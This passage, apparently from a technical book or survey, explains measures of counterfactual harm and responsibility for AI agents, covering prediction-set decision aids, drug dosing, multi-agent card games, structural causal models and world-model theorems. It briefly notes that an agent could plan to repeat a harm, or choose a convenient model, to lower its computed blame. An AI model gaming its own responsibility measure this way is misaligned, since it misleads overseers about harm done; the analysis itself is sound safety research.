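Experts are made to choose from the list because those who are free to ignore an aid benefit from it only if they can tell when it is wrong. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, found that people performed better when they had to choose from the list than when they could always go outside it. But the right label is sometimes missing from the list, and then an expert who would have found it without the aid will get the answer wrong.

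Straitouri and colleagues define counterfactual harm as the share of cases that the expert would have got right alone but gets wrong with the aid. If deploying the aid is the action and a wrong answer is the outcome, this is the same probability as expected but-for responsibility. Here, though, the measure applies to a piece of software, and the alternative is always the expert working alone.

### What solo answers reveal

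Before deployment, the designer has images with known labels, the classifier's scores, and the answers that experts gave on their own. If an expert was wrong alone, the aid can't harm that case. If the expert was right and the aid's list would leave out the true label, harm is certain. If the expert was right and the list includes the true label, the aid might still cause harm. For example, an expert who correctly picked "dog" out of sixteen labels might choose "bear" when the list offers only "dog" and "bear".

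Data cannot determine how often this happens, for the same reason that the delegating agent could not find out which world it was in. Straitouri and colleagues write that, without further assumptions, data cannot even bound the harm. That seems too strong, since the cases with a missing label give a lower bound and the experts' success rate alone gives an upper bound, though a very loose one.

They offer two assumptions, both expressing the idea that a shorter list is easier to choose from. *Counterfactual monotonicity* is about individual answers. It holds if an expert who would pick the true label from a long list would also pick it from any shorter version that still includes it, with everything else about the case unchanged. Like monotonicity in the drug lawsuit, it rules out one kind of case, here the expert who switches from "dog" to "bear". Harm then equals the share of cases in which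 the expert was right without the aid and the list omits the true label.

*Interventional monotonicity* is about success rates. For any given image, experts are at least as likely to pick the true label from the short list as from the long one. Some experts may still switch to "bear" if at least as many switch to "dog". When the true label is on the list, experts then make no more mistakes with the aid than without it, and the aid can harm only where they make a mistake with it. So harm on such an image is at most the error rate of experts working alone. Averaged over all images, harm lies between

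P(right alone, true label not on the list)

and

P(right alone, true label not on the list) + P(wrong alone, true label on the list).

Three invented images show what each assumption gives:

| Experts right alone | True label on the list? | Harm under counterfactual monotonicity | Harm under interventional monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | No | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 9 in 10 | Yes | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
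| 3 in 10 | Yes | 0 | 0 to 0.7 |

The last range is wider than it needs to be. Only 3 in 10 experts were right to begin with, so the aid can harm at most 3 in 10 experts, but the formula doesn't account for this limit.

Experiments can test interventional monotonicity because it is a claim about success rates under different lists. They could also refute counterfactual monotonicity, because it implies the interventional version, but they can't confirm it, just as trials couldn't confirm monotonicity for the drug.

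Straitouri and colleagues tested the assumption on data from the 2023 study. There were too few answers per image to estimate each image's success rate, so they grouped images by true label and difficulty, and participants by competence. As long as the task was not too easy, people did better with shorter lists, provided the lists contained the true label. This supports the assumption but doesn't establish it, because the assumption has to hold for every image and a group average can hide exceptions.

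### Choosing the threshold

The procedure adapts a statistical method called conformal risk control. The designer collects n cases with known labels and solo answers, picks a limit α, and counts, for each threshold t, the cases in which the expert was right alone and the list omits the true label. Raising t only lengthens the lists, so the count can never go up. The designer then uses the smallest t for which

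(count + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Adding the extra 1 amounts to assuming that the next, unseen case will be harmful. With a limit of 1 per cent, the designer can accept nine harmful cases out of 999, but none out of 99.

If new cases come from the same distribution, the probability that the next one is of this kind is at most α. This limit holds on average over possible samples, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that breaks it. The guarantee doesn't depend on any claim about what experts would otherwise have done. Counterfactual monotonicity is needed only to conclude that the aid causes no other harm. If experts also switched to "bear" in 2 per cent of cases, an aid certified at 1 per cent could be causing harm in 3 per cent.

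Under the weaker assumption, the designer has to limit the upper bound instead. Its first term falls and its second term rises as the lists get longer, so Straitouri and colleagues divide α between the two terms. This gives a lowest and a highest acceptable threshold, and there may be no threshold that satisfies both limits.

### Results with noisy photographs

Straitouri and colleagues tested the procedure on two sets of answers from people who sorted distorted photographs into sixteen categories, such as "dog", "oven" or "truck". In the first set, 145 people had given 32,431 answers without an aid. The researchers left out the most distorted images, which people classified poorly, and built aids from five different classifiers. Nobody had used these aids, so they estimated accuracy with a statistical model of how people choose. The second set, from the 2023 study, had 194,407 answers from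 2,751 people who used an aid built on a classifier called VGG19. For each of 50 random splits, the researchers chose thresholds on a tenth of the images and evaluated them on the rest.

With harm limits of 1 and 5 per cent, the thresholds usually kept harm below the limit. They were often stricter than necessary, though less so with more calibration data. Every aid with t below 1 caused some harm, and the 1 per cent limit ruled out the most accurate aids. On easier images, limiting harm hardly conflicted with accuracy. Straitouri and colleagues calculated harm on the test images with the same formula they had used to choose the thresholds, so these results test the statistical method but not the assumption of counterfactual monotonicity.

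Using only interventional monotonicity often gave wide ranges. For VGG19 on the most distorted images kept in the study, the upper bound on harm was about 0.23 at every threshold. People working alone were right on 77.1 per cent of these images and the classifier on 84.6 per cent. Together, the three figures imply that at t = 0, where the classifier decides, the aid corrects about 15 per cent of answers and makes about 8 per cent wrong that would have been right. This harm of 0.08 does not depend on any assumption about experts, because they have no choice to make. A designer who applied a 5 per cent limit to the upper bound would have to reject every threshold, including t = 1, where the aid changes nothing and the harm is 0.

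### A lower dose of an antipsychotic

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures how much worse off an action makes someone than a default action, such as no treatment, would have. Its definition starts from the answer an expert gave with the aid and compares it with the answer she would have given alone. Straitouri and colleagues start from the answer she gave alone and compare it with the one she would have given with the aid. They consider this more practical because it doesn't require deploying the aid. Both definitions give the same average over all cases, and the rule that experts must choose from the list makes it possible to calculate that average before deployment.

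No such rule exists for drugs. Richens and colleagues apply their measure to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model of how symptoms respond to the dose. The model comes from Crippa and Orsini (2016), who pooled five randomised trials in *Dose-response meta-analysis of differences in means*. The average benefit over a placebo peaks at 10.4 points on a symptom scale, at 19.3 mg a day. For a patient on dose a, Richens and colleagues write

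improvement = θ₁ × a + θ₂ × f(a) + ε,

where f is a fixed curve and θ₁, θ₂ and ε are random. They subtract the expected harm, multiplied by a weight, from the expected improvement and look for the best dose. With a weight of 100, it falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg. A dose that gives up 2 per cent of the improvement removes 90 per cent of the harm.

The counterfactual comes from the assumption that a patient would have had the same θ₁, θ₂ and ε on any other dose. The noise ε, however large, then cancels when one compares the patient with and without the drug. Only the variation in θ₁ and θ₂ remains. In Crippa and Orsini's model, this variation describes differences between studies, but Richens and colleagues in effect treat it as differences between patients.

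The trials can't test this. Scores within each dose group had a standard deviation of 18 to 29 points. If we assume normal distributions with a standard deviation of 25 points at every dose, we can calculate the harm at 19.3 mg under other assumptions about how a patient's outcomes with and without the drug are related.

| Assumption about the same patient's two outcomes | Share worse off on the drug | Expected harm, in points |
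|---|---|---|
| Same rank among patients either way | 0% | 0 |
| Richens and colleagues' model | 0.4% | 0.005 |
| Independent | 38% | 9.5 |
| Opposite rank (best without the drug is worst with it) | 42% | 15.2 |

All four fit the trials about equally well. The 90 per cent reduction is therefore a reduction of 0.005 points, in a model that makes the harm tiny to begin with. If the two outcomes were independent, the peak dose would be the least harmful of all the doses above zero, so there would be no reason to prefer 17.3 mg. With a weight of 10 or 100, the best choice would be to give nobody the drug. Independence is hardly plausible for the same patient's symptoms, and neither is a complete reversal. But a belief that patients who do well untreated would also tend to do well on the drug doesn't tell us whether the harm is 0.005 points or 3. (Whether doctors should weigh such a quantity at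 all is a separate dispute.)

### Limits that an agent can apply in advance

Because a designer will often not know the true model, Richens and colleagues suggest using an upper bound on harm instead, which guarantees that the agent is at least as cautious as intended. For the drug, using the 15.2-point bound would rule out treatment at any weight on harm above about 0.7, just as the 0.23 bound ruled out every version of the decision aid. A designer could reasonably accept this for an optional product, but withholding an antipsychotic leaves patients with their symptoms.

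They also prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions in some changed environment, even if the agent retrains there. To show this, they construct environments that, like worlds A and B, give identical outcome data but differ in how much harm an action does. They conclude that agents need to reason about counterfactuals, but even an agent that does so can't tell which of those environments it is in.

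An agent sometimes knows enough about its own action to work out what would have happened had it acted differently. In another of their examples, an AI assistant manages Alice's $80 investment, which has an expected return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10, or cancel the investment. If its trades don't move the market, the return shows what Alice would have received had the assistant done nothing. An assistant that puts a weight of about 12 or more on harm chooses the trade that adds $10. An assistant that penalises variance never chooses that trade, and it cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough.

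The decision aid is partly like this, because an expert can't choose a label that isn't on the list. If designers let experts overrule the aid, some would correctly answer cases that the strict version makes them get wrong. But leaving the correct label off the list would then no longer guarantee a mistake, and the designers could not tell how many cases the aid would harm from experts' unaided answers alone.

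## Agents playing a card game: responsibility over many steps

An agent often acts many times before anyone can judge the result, and other agents may act alongside it. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) measure responsibility in such a setting, a team version of the card game Goofspiel.

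Two pairs of players compete for prize cards worth 1 to N points, which come up in random order. Each player starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, all four players reveal a card at the same time, and the pair with the higher total wins the prize, or nobody does if the totals are equal. The players discard the cards they have used, and after N rounds the pair with more points wins.

The study measures the responsibility of agents 0 and 1, who play as a pair. Agent 0 plays the card that matches the prize if it still has that card. Agent 1 plays its highest card for valuable prizes and its lowest for the rest. The opponents choose at random from cards no higher than the prize if they are ahead, and from cards no lower than the prize otherwise.

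In one five-round game, the prizes come up in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Everybody plays the card equal to the prize, so every round is a tie and the game ends 0–0. Triantafyllou and colleagues find 19 minimal sets of changes that would have made the agents win. In one of them, agent 0 plays its 1 in the first round, which gives up the biggest prize but saves its 5 for the end, and the agents win by a point. Agent 0's first card was therefore a but-for cause of the draw, and agent 0's degree of responsibility is 1. Agent 1 could not have won the game by changing a single card, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2.

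These figures depend on choices the opponents never had to make. While the score was level, the rules left them one permitted card in each round. If agent 0 had given up the first prize, the opponents would have been ahead and would have started choosing at random. If both had then played a 3 followed by a 2, the agents would have won the prizes worth 4 and 3, lost the one worth 2 and won the last, for a score of 8–7. But if both had played a 1 followed by a 2, they would have kept their strongest cards, and the agents could not have won whatever agent 0 had played first. The record of the game fits both possibilities. Triantafyllou and colleagues could tell which was true only because they had simulated the game and knew its noise values.

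### Rewriting a decision process as equations

A decision process consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and actions. In Goofspiel, the state includes the players' hands, the score and the prize on the table. Each agent sees part of the state and chooses a card based on what it has seen, using a rule called its policy. The transition probabilities are on rung two, so they don't determine which state would have followed in a particular game if an agent had acted differently.

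To answer that question, Triantafyllou and colleagues turn the process into a structural causal model. Every random step becomes an equation with its own independent noise:

next state = g(current state, actions, noise for this step).

The players' random choices get equations of the same kind. Any decision process can be written this way. Each setting of the noise then produces exactly one game, and changing an action while keeping the noise fixed shows how that game would have gone.

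But many sets of equations fit the same transition probabilities. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows this with a step that has four possible next states.

| Next state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

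One way to produce these probabilities is to lay the four states end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability. The noise is a random point on the line, and the next state is the one it lands in. Suppose the agent's action led to state 2. Whether the states are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 3, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, the same point would have led to state 3 with the first order and state 4 with the second.

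Suppose states 2 and 4 are failures and states 1 and 3 are successes. With the order 1, 2, 3, 4, the alternative would certainly have succeeded, so the agent's but-for responsibility for the failure is 1. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, the alternative would certainly have failed too, so the responsibility is 0. No experiment could distinguish the two orders. In a game with many steps, we have to choose an order wherever chance plays a part, and the order chosen at one step affects the situation at the next.

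### Actions that respond to other actions

Even when the noise is known, sequences of actions raise another problem, because later actions respond to earlier ones. Triantafyllou and colleagues illustrate this with an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water. His policy is to poison it unless it already contains poison. He poisons it the first time, leaves it alone the second, and the victim dies. Changing only his first action would not have saved the victim, because he would then have poisoned the water the second time. The smallest set of actions that passes the but-for test therefore includes leaving the water alone, which hardly seems a cause of death.

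Their remedy is a property they call counterfactual eligibility. An action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information at that step in the changed scenario. If the assassin had not poisoned the water, he would have found it clean later, so his later decision to leave it alone is not eligible. It counts instead as a circumstance that would have to change.

In another example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, and the victim dies. Halpern's modified definition of causation may hold other actions fixed. With the poison kept in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the definition makes the bodyguard a cause of the death, although the assassin would actually have responded by poisoning the water. The second property, actual cause-witness minimality, requires that no smaller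 part of a cause and its changed circumstances be enough by itself to prevent the outcome. This excludes the bodyguard, because changing the assassin's action alone would have saved the victim.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that has both properties, and they test the older definitions against it on simulated games. They used 50 games for each hand size from four to eight cards, and the agents lost or drew every game. In at least half of the six-card games, where the agents make 12 choices in total, Halpern's definition counted at least two ineligible choices as parts of causes, and the but-for test applied to sets of actions counted at least three. Halpern's definition also typically found at least 13 causes in a six-card game, of which four or more were not minimal.

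The researchers then computed each agent's responsibility before and after correcting the list of causes. The largest total change in any game ranged from 50 to 112 per cent, depending on the formula that turned causes into responsibility. Each total adds the absolute changes for both agents, so the scale apparently runs to 200 per cent. Chockler and Halpern's formula was the most sensitive to ineligible actions, but removing non-minimal causes changed its results in only one of the 250 games.

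The choice of formula matters as well. In the poisoning example, Chockler and Halpern's measure gives the assassin responsibility 1/2, but it would have given him 1 if his policy had been to try only once. An agent that wanted a low score could therefore plan to repeat the harm if its first attempt failed. Triantafyllou and colleagues close this loophole by not counting changes to the agent's own later actions as changed circumstances, and some of their formulas average over all the causes they find. For the 0–0 game, averaging equally over the 19 sets gives:

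| Formula | Agent 0 | Agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's measure | 1 | 0.50 |
| Average over all 19 sets | 0.32 | 0.61 |

Agent 0 has the easiest way to win, but agent 1 has more ways to win. The two formulas assign more responsibility to different agents, although they use the same game, noise and list of causes.

### Searching for causes when the noise is unknown

Finding every cause by exhaustive search can take more than 10 billion simulated steps for one game of Euchre with ten cards per player, and 6.2 billion for one game of Spades. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a more efficient search that builds up a set of changes one at a time. It picks a round, an agent and a different card, replays the game, and spends more effort on branches where it has already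 found high responsibility. Once a set of changes reverses the result, the search ignores larger sets that contain it. In the paper's experiments, it needed at most 420,000 steps to find the exact responsibilities in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades.

They also drop the assumption that the noise is known. They sample ten settings of the noise that could have produced the record of a game, compute each agent's responsibility in each setting, and take the average. This average is Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, with the ten settings as the candidate situations. The estimates for both agents were within 0.25 of the correct values in more than 75 per cent of runs. In Goofspiel with nine cards, they were within 0.15 in 86 per cent of runs.

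More computation does not remove the remaining error if the record of the game contains too little information about the noise. Triantafyllou and Radanovic use a single class of equations throughout, so the error they measure does not include any error from choosing the wrong class.

### The Gumbel-max model

That class of equations is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced for counterfactuals and the Goofspiel study also uses. For each possible next state, the model draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is fixed and has a long right tail, and adds it to the logarithm of the state's probability. The state with the highest total occurs. This reproduces any set of transition probabilities exactly. To work out what another action would have led to, one keeps the same draws and uses that action's probabilities instead.

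Oberst and Sontag favour the model because it has a property they call counterfactual stability. Suppose state i happened. Another state j could have happened instead, under a different action, only if that action multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i:

P(j under the alternative) / P(j under the action taken) > P(i under the alternative) / P(i under the action taken).

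In the four-state example, the alternative leaves state 2 just as likely and makes state 3 less likely. It would be odd if switching to the alternative turned state 2 into state 3, and counterfactual stability rules this out. The alternative would have led to state 2 again or to state 4.

With only two outcomes, the property is enough to determine expected but-for responsibility. A task goes well with probability 0.7 if the agent delegates it and 0.8 if the agent does it itself. The property then implies that any task that went well when delegated would also have gone well if the agent had done it. Expected but-for responsibility for delegating is therefore the difference between the probabilities of a bad outcome, 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

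The Gumbel-max equations give the same result directly. With two outcomes, only the difference between the two Gumbel draws matters, so each task has a single hidden number. The task ends badly if that number is below a threshold, which is higher when the agent delegates. This is world A. Oberst and Sontag prove more generally that, for two actions and two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity.

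An agent that adopts the Gumbel-max model therefore always estimates its responsibility at the lowest value consistent with the trial data. It would delegate even in world B. Oberst and Sontag were looking for a model with plausible counterfactuals, not a lenient one, but a designer who wants the agent to be cautious about harm should not use the Gumbel-max model as a default.

With more than two outcomes, the Gumbel-max model need not give the lowest possible expected but-for responsibility. Suppose states 2 and 3 are the failures in the four-state example. Failure has probability 0.55 under the action taken and 0.5 under the alternative, so expected but-for responsibility is at least 0.05. State 1, a success, cannot happen under the alternative, and in the Gumbel-max model some cases that end there would have ended in state 2 or 3 under the alternative. The action therefore prevents failure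 in some cases, so it must cause failure in more than 5 per cent of cases to produce the 0.05 difference.

Oberst and Sontag used counterfactuals for a more modest purpose, to pick out cases for a doctor to review. They simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, learned a decision process from the records without including glucose levels or diabetes, and derived a treatment policy from it. Standard evaluation methods suggested that this policy was better than the one in the records, but it was worse. According to the model, about 10 per cent of the patients died but would probably have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, they found that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. A reviewer can catch such an error, but nobody would be checking the counterfactuals if an agent used them to calculate its own blame.

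### Putting the states in order

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses a different assumption, noise monotonicity. Each variable has a single numerical noise term, and the variable's possible values have a fixed order. In any given circumstances, a higher noise value never gives the variable a value earlier in that order. In the four-state example, the arrangements of states along a line are models of this kind.

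The assumption makes joint probabilities easy to calculate. The probability that a variable would take the value x in one set of circumstances and y in another is

max(0, min[P₁(up to x), P₂(up to y)] − max[P₁(before x), P₂(before y)]),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in the two circumstances, and "up to" and "before" refer to the order. This is the length of the overlap between two stretches of the line. If bad outcomes come before good ones, "bad if delegated" covers 0 to 0.3 and "good if the agent does it" covers 0.2 to 1, so they overlap by 0.1. Putting good outcomes first also gives 0.1, because reversing the order and the noise together leaves every case as it was. For two outcomes, noise monotonicity is thus as lenient as the Gumbel-max model.

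With three states, there are three models, depending on which state is in the middle. With four states there are twelve, and the example showed that two of them can give responsibilities of 0 and 1. The 2024 paper also proves that any choice of orders is compatible with any decision process, so no data could show that an order is wrong.

To test the effect of calculating with a wrong order, the researchers simulated six agents moving through a network by going up, down or straight on, with a known order for the three moves. A wrong order could produce large errors, but the error was fairly low when the correct order was exactly reversed. The reversed model is the same as the correct one, so the remaining error was presumably sampling error.

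Triantafyllou and colleagues use noise monotonicity to separate the effects of agents that respond to each other. In one simulation, an AI system recommends treatments for sepsis and a clinician can override them. A different recommendation might have saved a patient because the treatment was better, or because it would have made the clinician act differently later. The agent-specific effect measures the influence through the clinician's later actions. To calculate it, they keep the AI system's actual actions but change the clinician's to those she would have taken after the different recommendation. They prove that this effect is identifiable if the noise terms are independent and every variable is noise-monotonic in a known order.

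They then looked at alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8. When trust in the AI system was fairly high, close to 40 per cent of its alternative actions of this kind had an effect of more than 0.75 through the clinician alone. A measure that attributed the whole effect to the AI system's choice of treatment would miss this.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) goes further and divides up the whole effect of an action. In a simulated case where treatment failed, the clinician had accepted a recommendation at step 10 to ventilate the patient. If she had given drugs to raise blood pressure instead, the treatment would have had an 82 per cent chance of success. Of those 82 percentage points, 37 come from how the clinician and the AI system would have acted afterwards,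 and 45 from changes in the patient's condition.

The decomposition paper acknowledges that noise monotonicity restricts only the counterfactuals of the process, not the probabilities of the process itself. The 82 per cent and its division therefore hold for one ordering of the patient's possible states. When a state combines heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level, it is hard to see why any one ordering would be right.

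### Bounds over many steps

An agent can also calculate a range without such assumptions. The earlier bounds for two outcomes extend to decision processes, but the obvious method is impractical. It lists every function from states and actions to next states, then finds the lowest and highest values that any probability distribution over these functions can give while fitting the data. With only ten states and two actions, there are 10²⁰ functions.

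Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the answer reduces to short formulas when there are no hidden common causes. Suppose a transition of probability q was observed, and another action would lead to state s with probability p. Without further assumptions, the probability that the other action would have led to s in that same case lies between

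max(0, [p − (1 − q)] / q) and min(1, p / q).

For a delegated task that ended badly, with q = 0.3 and p = 0.8, this range is one third to 1, the same as we found earlier for the probability of necessity.

Because such ranges can be very wide, Lally and colleagues also offer two assumptions to narrow them. The first is counterfactual stability, applied to the observed transition. The second is that an outcome that could have occurred but didn't is no more likely in the counterfactual case than in a new one. (They call this counterfactual monotonicity, but it differs from the assumption of that name about lists of labels.) For the delegated task, their formulas give a range of one third to 0.8. Multiplying by the 0.3 probability of a bad outcome gives an expected but-for responsibility of 0.1 to 0.24, which covers everything from world A to independent draws and excludes world B. This range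 is less lenient than the Gumbel-max model, and its upper end is still above the agent's limit of 0.15.

In simulations, the assumptions made less difference than the amount of chance in the environment. The table shows the average width of the ranges, excluding impossible transitions.

| Environment | No assumptions | Both assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, moves succeed 90% of the time | 0.100 | 0.082 |
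| Sepsis treatment | 0.140 | 0.138 |
| Aircraft control | 0.190 | 0.180 |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.307 |
| Grid, moves succeed 40% of the time | 0.646 | 0.552 |

Lally and colleagues warn that loose bounds compound over several steps. If five delegated tasks in a row ended badly, the probability that all five would have gone well had the agent done them itself is between (1/3)⁵, or 0.004, and 1. While the counterfactual run matches the observed one, the next state is known and the bounds are equal. Uncertainty begins when the runs diverge, because what happened in one state may reveal little about what would have happened in another.

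But longer runs don't always make the agent's decision harder. Suppose a project of n tasks fails if any task fails. The agent must either delegate every task or do them all itself, and the noise is independent across tasks. If a share r of single tasks ends badly only when delegated, the expected but-for responsibility for delegating the whole project is 0.8ⁿ − (0.8 − r)ⁿ. Varying r from 0.1 to 0.3 gives the range for this responsibility.

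| Number of tasks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

With three or five tasks, even the lowest figure is above the limit of 0.15, so the agent must not delegate, whichever world it is in. With ten tasks, even the highest figure is below the limit, so the agent may delegate. It would fail at a ten-task project 89 per cent of the time even without delegating, which leaves few cases where delegating could cause the failure.

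Lally and colleagues use their ranges to find policies that would have earned as much reward as possible in the worst compatible model. These policies tend to stay close to what the agent actually did, because the ranges are narrowest there. In all five environments, their worst-case rewards were higher on average than those of policies based on the Gumbel-max model. This was guaranteed because the policies maximise worst-case reward, but the gap was sometimes large. In the sepsis simulation, the averages were 1,660 and −85. However, a cautious policy may miss improvements that were available.

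Bounds are harder to compute when the state is hidden, as when a tumour grows between screenings. Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, calculate upper and lower bounds for such a model in a breast cancer case study. This requires polynomial optimisation, which they approximate with random samples.

Lally and colleagues assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly, so their ranges cover only uncertainty about the equations. An agent that has estimated these probabilities from a limited number of runs is also uncertain about them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derives formulas for ranges that cover both kinds of uncertainty. Its method then searches for a policy that guarantees a chosen expected reward in every compatible model while changing as few of the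 original actions as possible.

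## An agent that learns a model of its world

In the cases so far, probabilities came from trials, records or simulators that researchers had built. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that learns to act well in many different circumstances must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. The agent could use that model instead to estimate its own blame, if the model contains enough information.

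Their agent makes a single decision. It sees some features of its environment, chooses, and receives a utility that depends on its choice and on the environment. The theorem has several conditions:

- Whoever wants to recover the model knows the utility function.
- The decision doesn't change any part of the environment that affects the utility. Labelling a photograph qualifies, and driving a car does not.
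- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent chooses well after every "local" change to the environment. Such a change fixes a variable, or remaps its values without regard to the other variables. The agent must also cope with random mixtures of these changes, including changes to variables it can't see.

For almost all tasks that meet these conditions, the agent's choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the utility. ("Almost all" has the same meaning as in the causal hierarchy theorem.)

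### Recovering the model from choices

Suppose a doctor can give patients a painkiller that is worth 3 to those with a certain disease and −1 to those without it. Withholding it is worth 0. If a share p of patients have the disease, giving the painkiller to everyone is worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1 on average. An observer who can't diagnose the disease wants to know p, but sees only that the doctor gives the painkiller.

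The doctor then moves to a ward where a share q of the patients come from the original population and the rest have been cured of the disease. The painkiller is now worth 4pq − 1 on average. If the doctor stops giving it when q drops below 0.5, then 4p × 0.5 = 1, so p is 0.5.

Next, the observer cures a second disease in everybody and repeats the procedure. If the doctor now stops at q = 0.83, p has fallen to 0.3, so the second disease must be a cause of the first. Richens and Everitt's proof works backwards from the utility in this way until it has covered every variable.

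The method can still recover the probabilities from an agent whose choices fall slightly short of the best, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, though it may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tried a simple version on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables, one of which could influence the other. They simulated agents that sometimes made the worse decision. Even when an agent could lose up to 30 per cent of the difference in expected utility between its two options, the method found the right causal structure in about 90 per cent of environments. Guessing the direction would be right half the time. They calculated the agents' choices instead of training the agents, so the experiment tests the recovery method but not whether trained systems meet the theorem's conditions.

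### Which rung the model reaches

The recovered model is enough to answer every rung-two question about the variables it covers. It consists of a graph and probabilities, without equations for how each variable depends on noise, so it doesn't in general determine the answers to rung-three questions. Richens and Everitt suggest that people could use such models to align agents through formal definitions of intention, deception and harm. A rung-two model is enough to calculate blameworthiness by risk difference, but not the measure of harm in the antipsychotic example.

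Yet in the tasks the theorem covers, expected but-for responsibility is easy to calculate, because the decision doesn't change the environment and the utility function gives the result of every decision in every environment. If an agent labels a photograph of a dog "bear", the utility function also gives the score for "dog". The agent needs only the probabilities of the environments, which it has learned.

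Delegating a task is different because the choice sets off a different process, whose result depends on the hidden number U in an unknown way. Telling the agent how the result depends on U would reveal whether it is in world A or world B. Assuming a known utility function would therefore give the agent the information it lacks.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that act repeatedly and change their environment as they go. The environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and the agent sees the current state. The agent must be able to pursue goals made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, and for each goal its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Its choices then reveal the probability p of any transition with an error of at most

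√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The observer gives the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways and sees which it chooses. For example, the observer could tell the delegating agent to delegate 100 tasks and to bet, with its first move, on whether more than 30 of them will end badly. By varying this threshold, the observer finds the point at which the agent switches its bet, and so learns roughly what failure rate the agent expects. If the agent can handle 101 sub-goals with 90 per cent of the best possible success rate, the formula gives an error of at most 0.07 in estimating a failure rate of 0.3.

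An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not reveal a model of its world. To choose well on the next task, the delegating agent only has to know that it fails less often than the other system. Richens, Abel and colleagues prove that even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices put no useful limits on the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to the cases in its title and shows that the result also holds for less general agents, because the goals need to combine only two alternatives.

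All these results concern transition probabilities, which are on rung two. As the card game showed, many sets of equations fit the same transition probabilities. A very capable agent must therefore know that 30 per cent of tasks end badly when it delegates them and 20 per cent when it does them itself, but it doesn't have to know how often the same task would end badly whether or not it was delegated.

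### The same seed with a different action

A learned model may appear to go further than this. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term "world model" now covers learned simulators and generative video models as well as models that predict the next state. Many such simulators take a situation, an action and a random seed, a number that determines all the simulator's random draws. An agent could run its simulator with the action it took, then again with the same seed and a different action, and treat the second run as what would have happened if it had taken that action instead.

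The answer is definite because a simulator with a seed is a structural causal model. But the data determine only how often each result occurs across all seeds. Which results share a seed depends on how the simulator works internally.

Suppose a simulator of the delegation example picks each result by drawing a random point on a line from 0 to 1, as in the four-state example, and places the results along the line in alphabetical order. The table compares three versions of this simulator.

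| Version of the simulator | Delegated task ends badly if | Agent's own task ends badly if | Ends badly only if delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results are "failed" and "succeeded" for both options | number is below 0.3 | number is below 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Same labels, but a delegated run uses up one extra random number first | second number is below 0.3 | first number is below 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Results are "failed" and "succeeded" for delegated tasks, "completed" and "failed" for the agent's own | number is below 0.3 | number is above 0.8 | 0.30 |

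All three versions predict the failure rates perfectly, but an agent with a limit of 0.15 on its expected responsibility may delegate only if it uses the first. Renaming "completed" to "succeeded" in the third version would cut the agent's expected responsibility for delegating from 0.3 to 0.1 without changing any predictions.

A neural network also needs a rule for turning random numbers into results. That rule can be as unsuitable for measuring responsibility as alphabetical order, and it is much harder to see. Training doesn't correct the rule, because it only compares the simulator's predictions with what happened, and each real task shows the result of only one action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* points out that a world model need capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. How a simulator pairs results across actions isn't relevant to prediction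 or planning.

Engineers often reuse seeds for a different reason, to compare two policies with less random error. This is harmless, since the average difference between the policies is the same whichever results share a seed. (Replaying a seed is also a different matter when the real system is itself a program that ran on that seed.)

### A Bayesian agent

An agent might avoid relying on one simulator by spreading its belief over many models and updating on evidence. For any two models, Bayes' theorem gives

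P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)] = P(A) / P(B).

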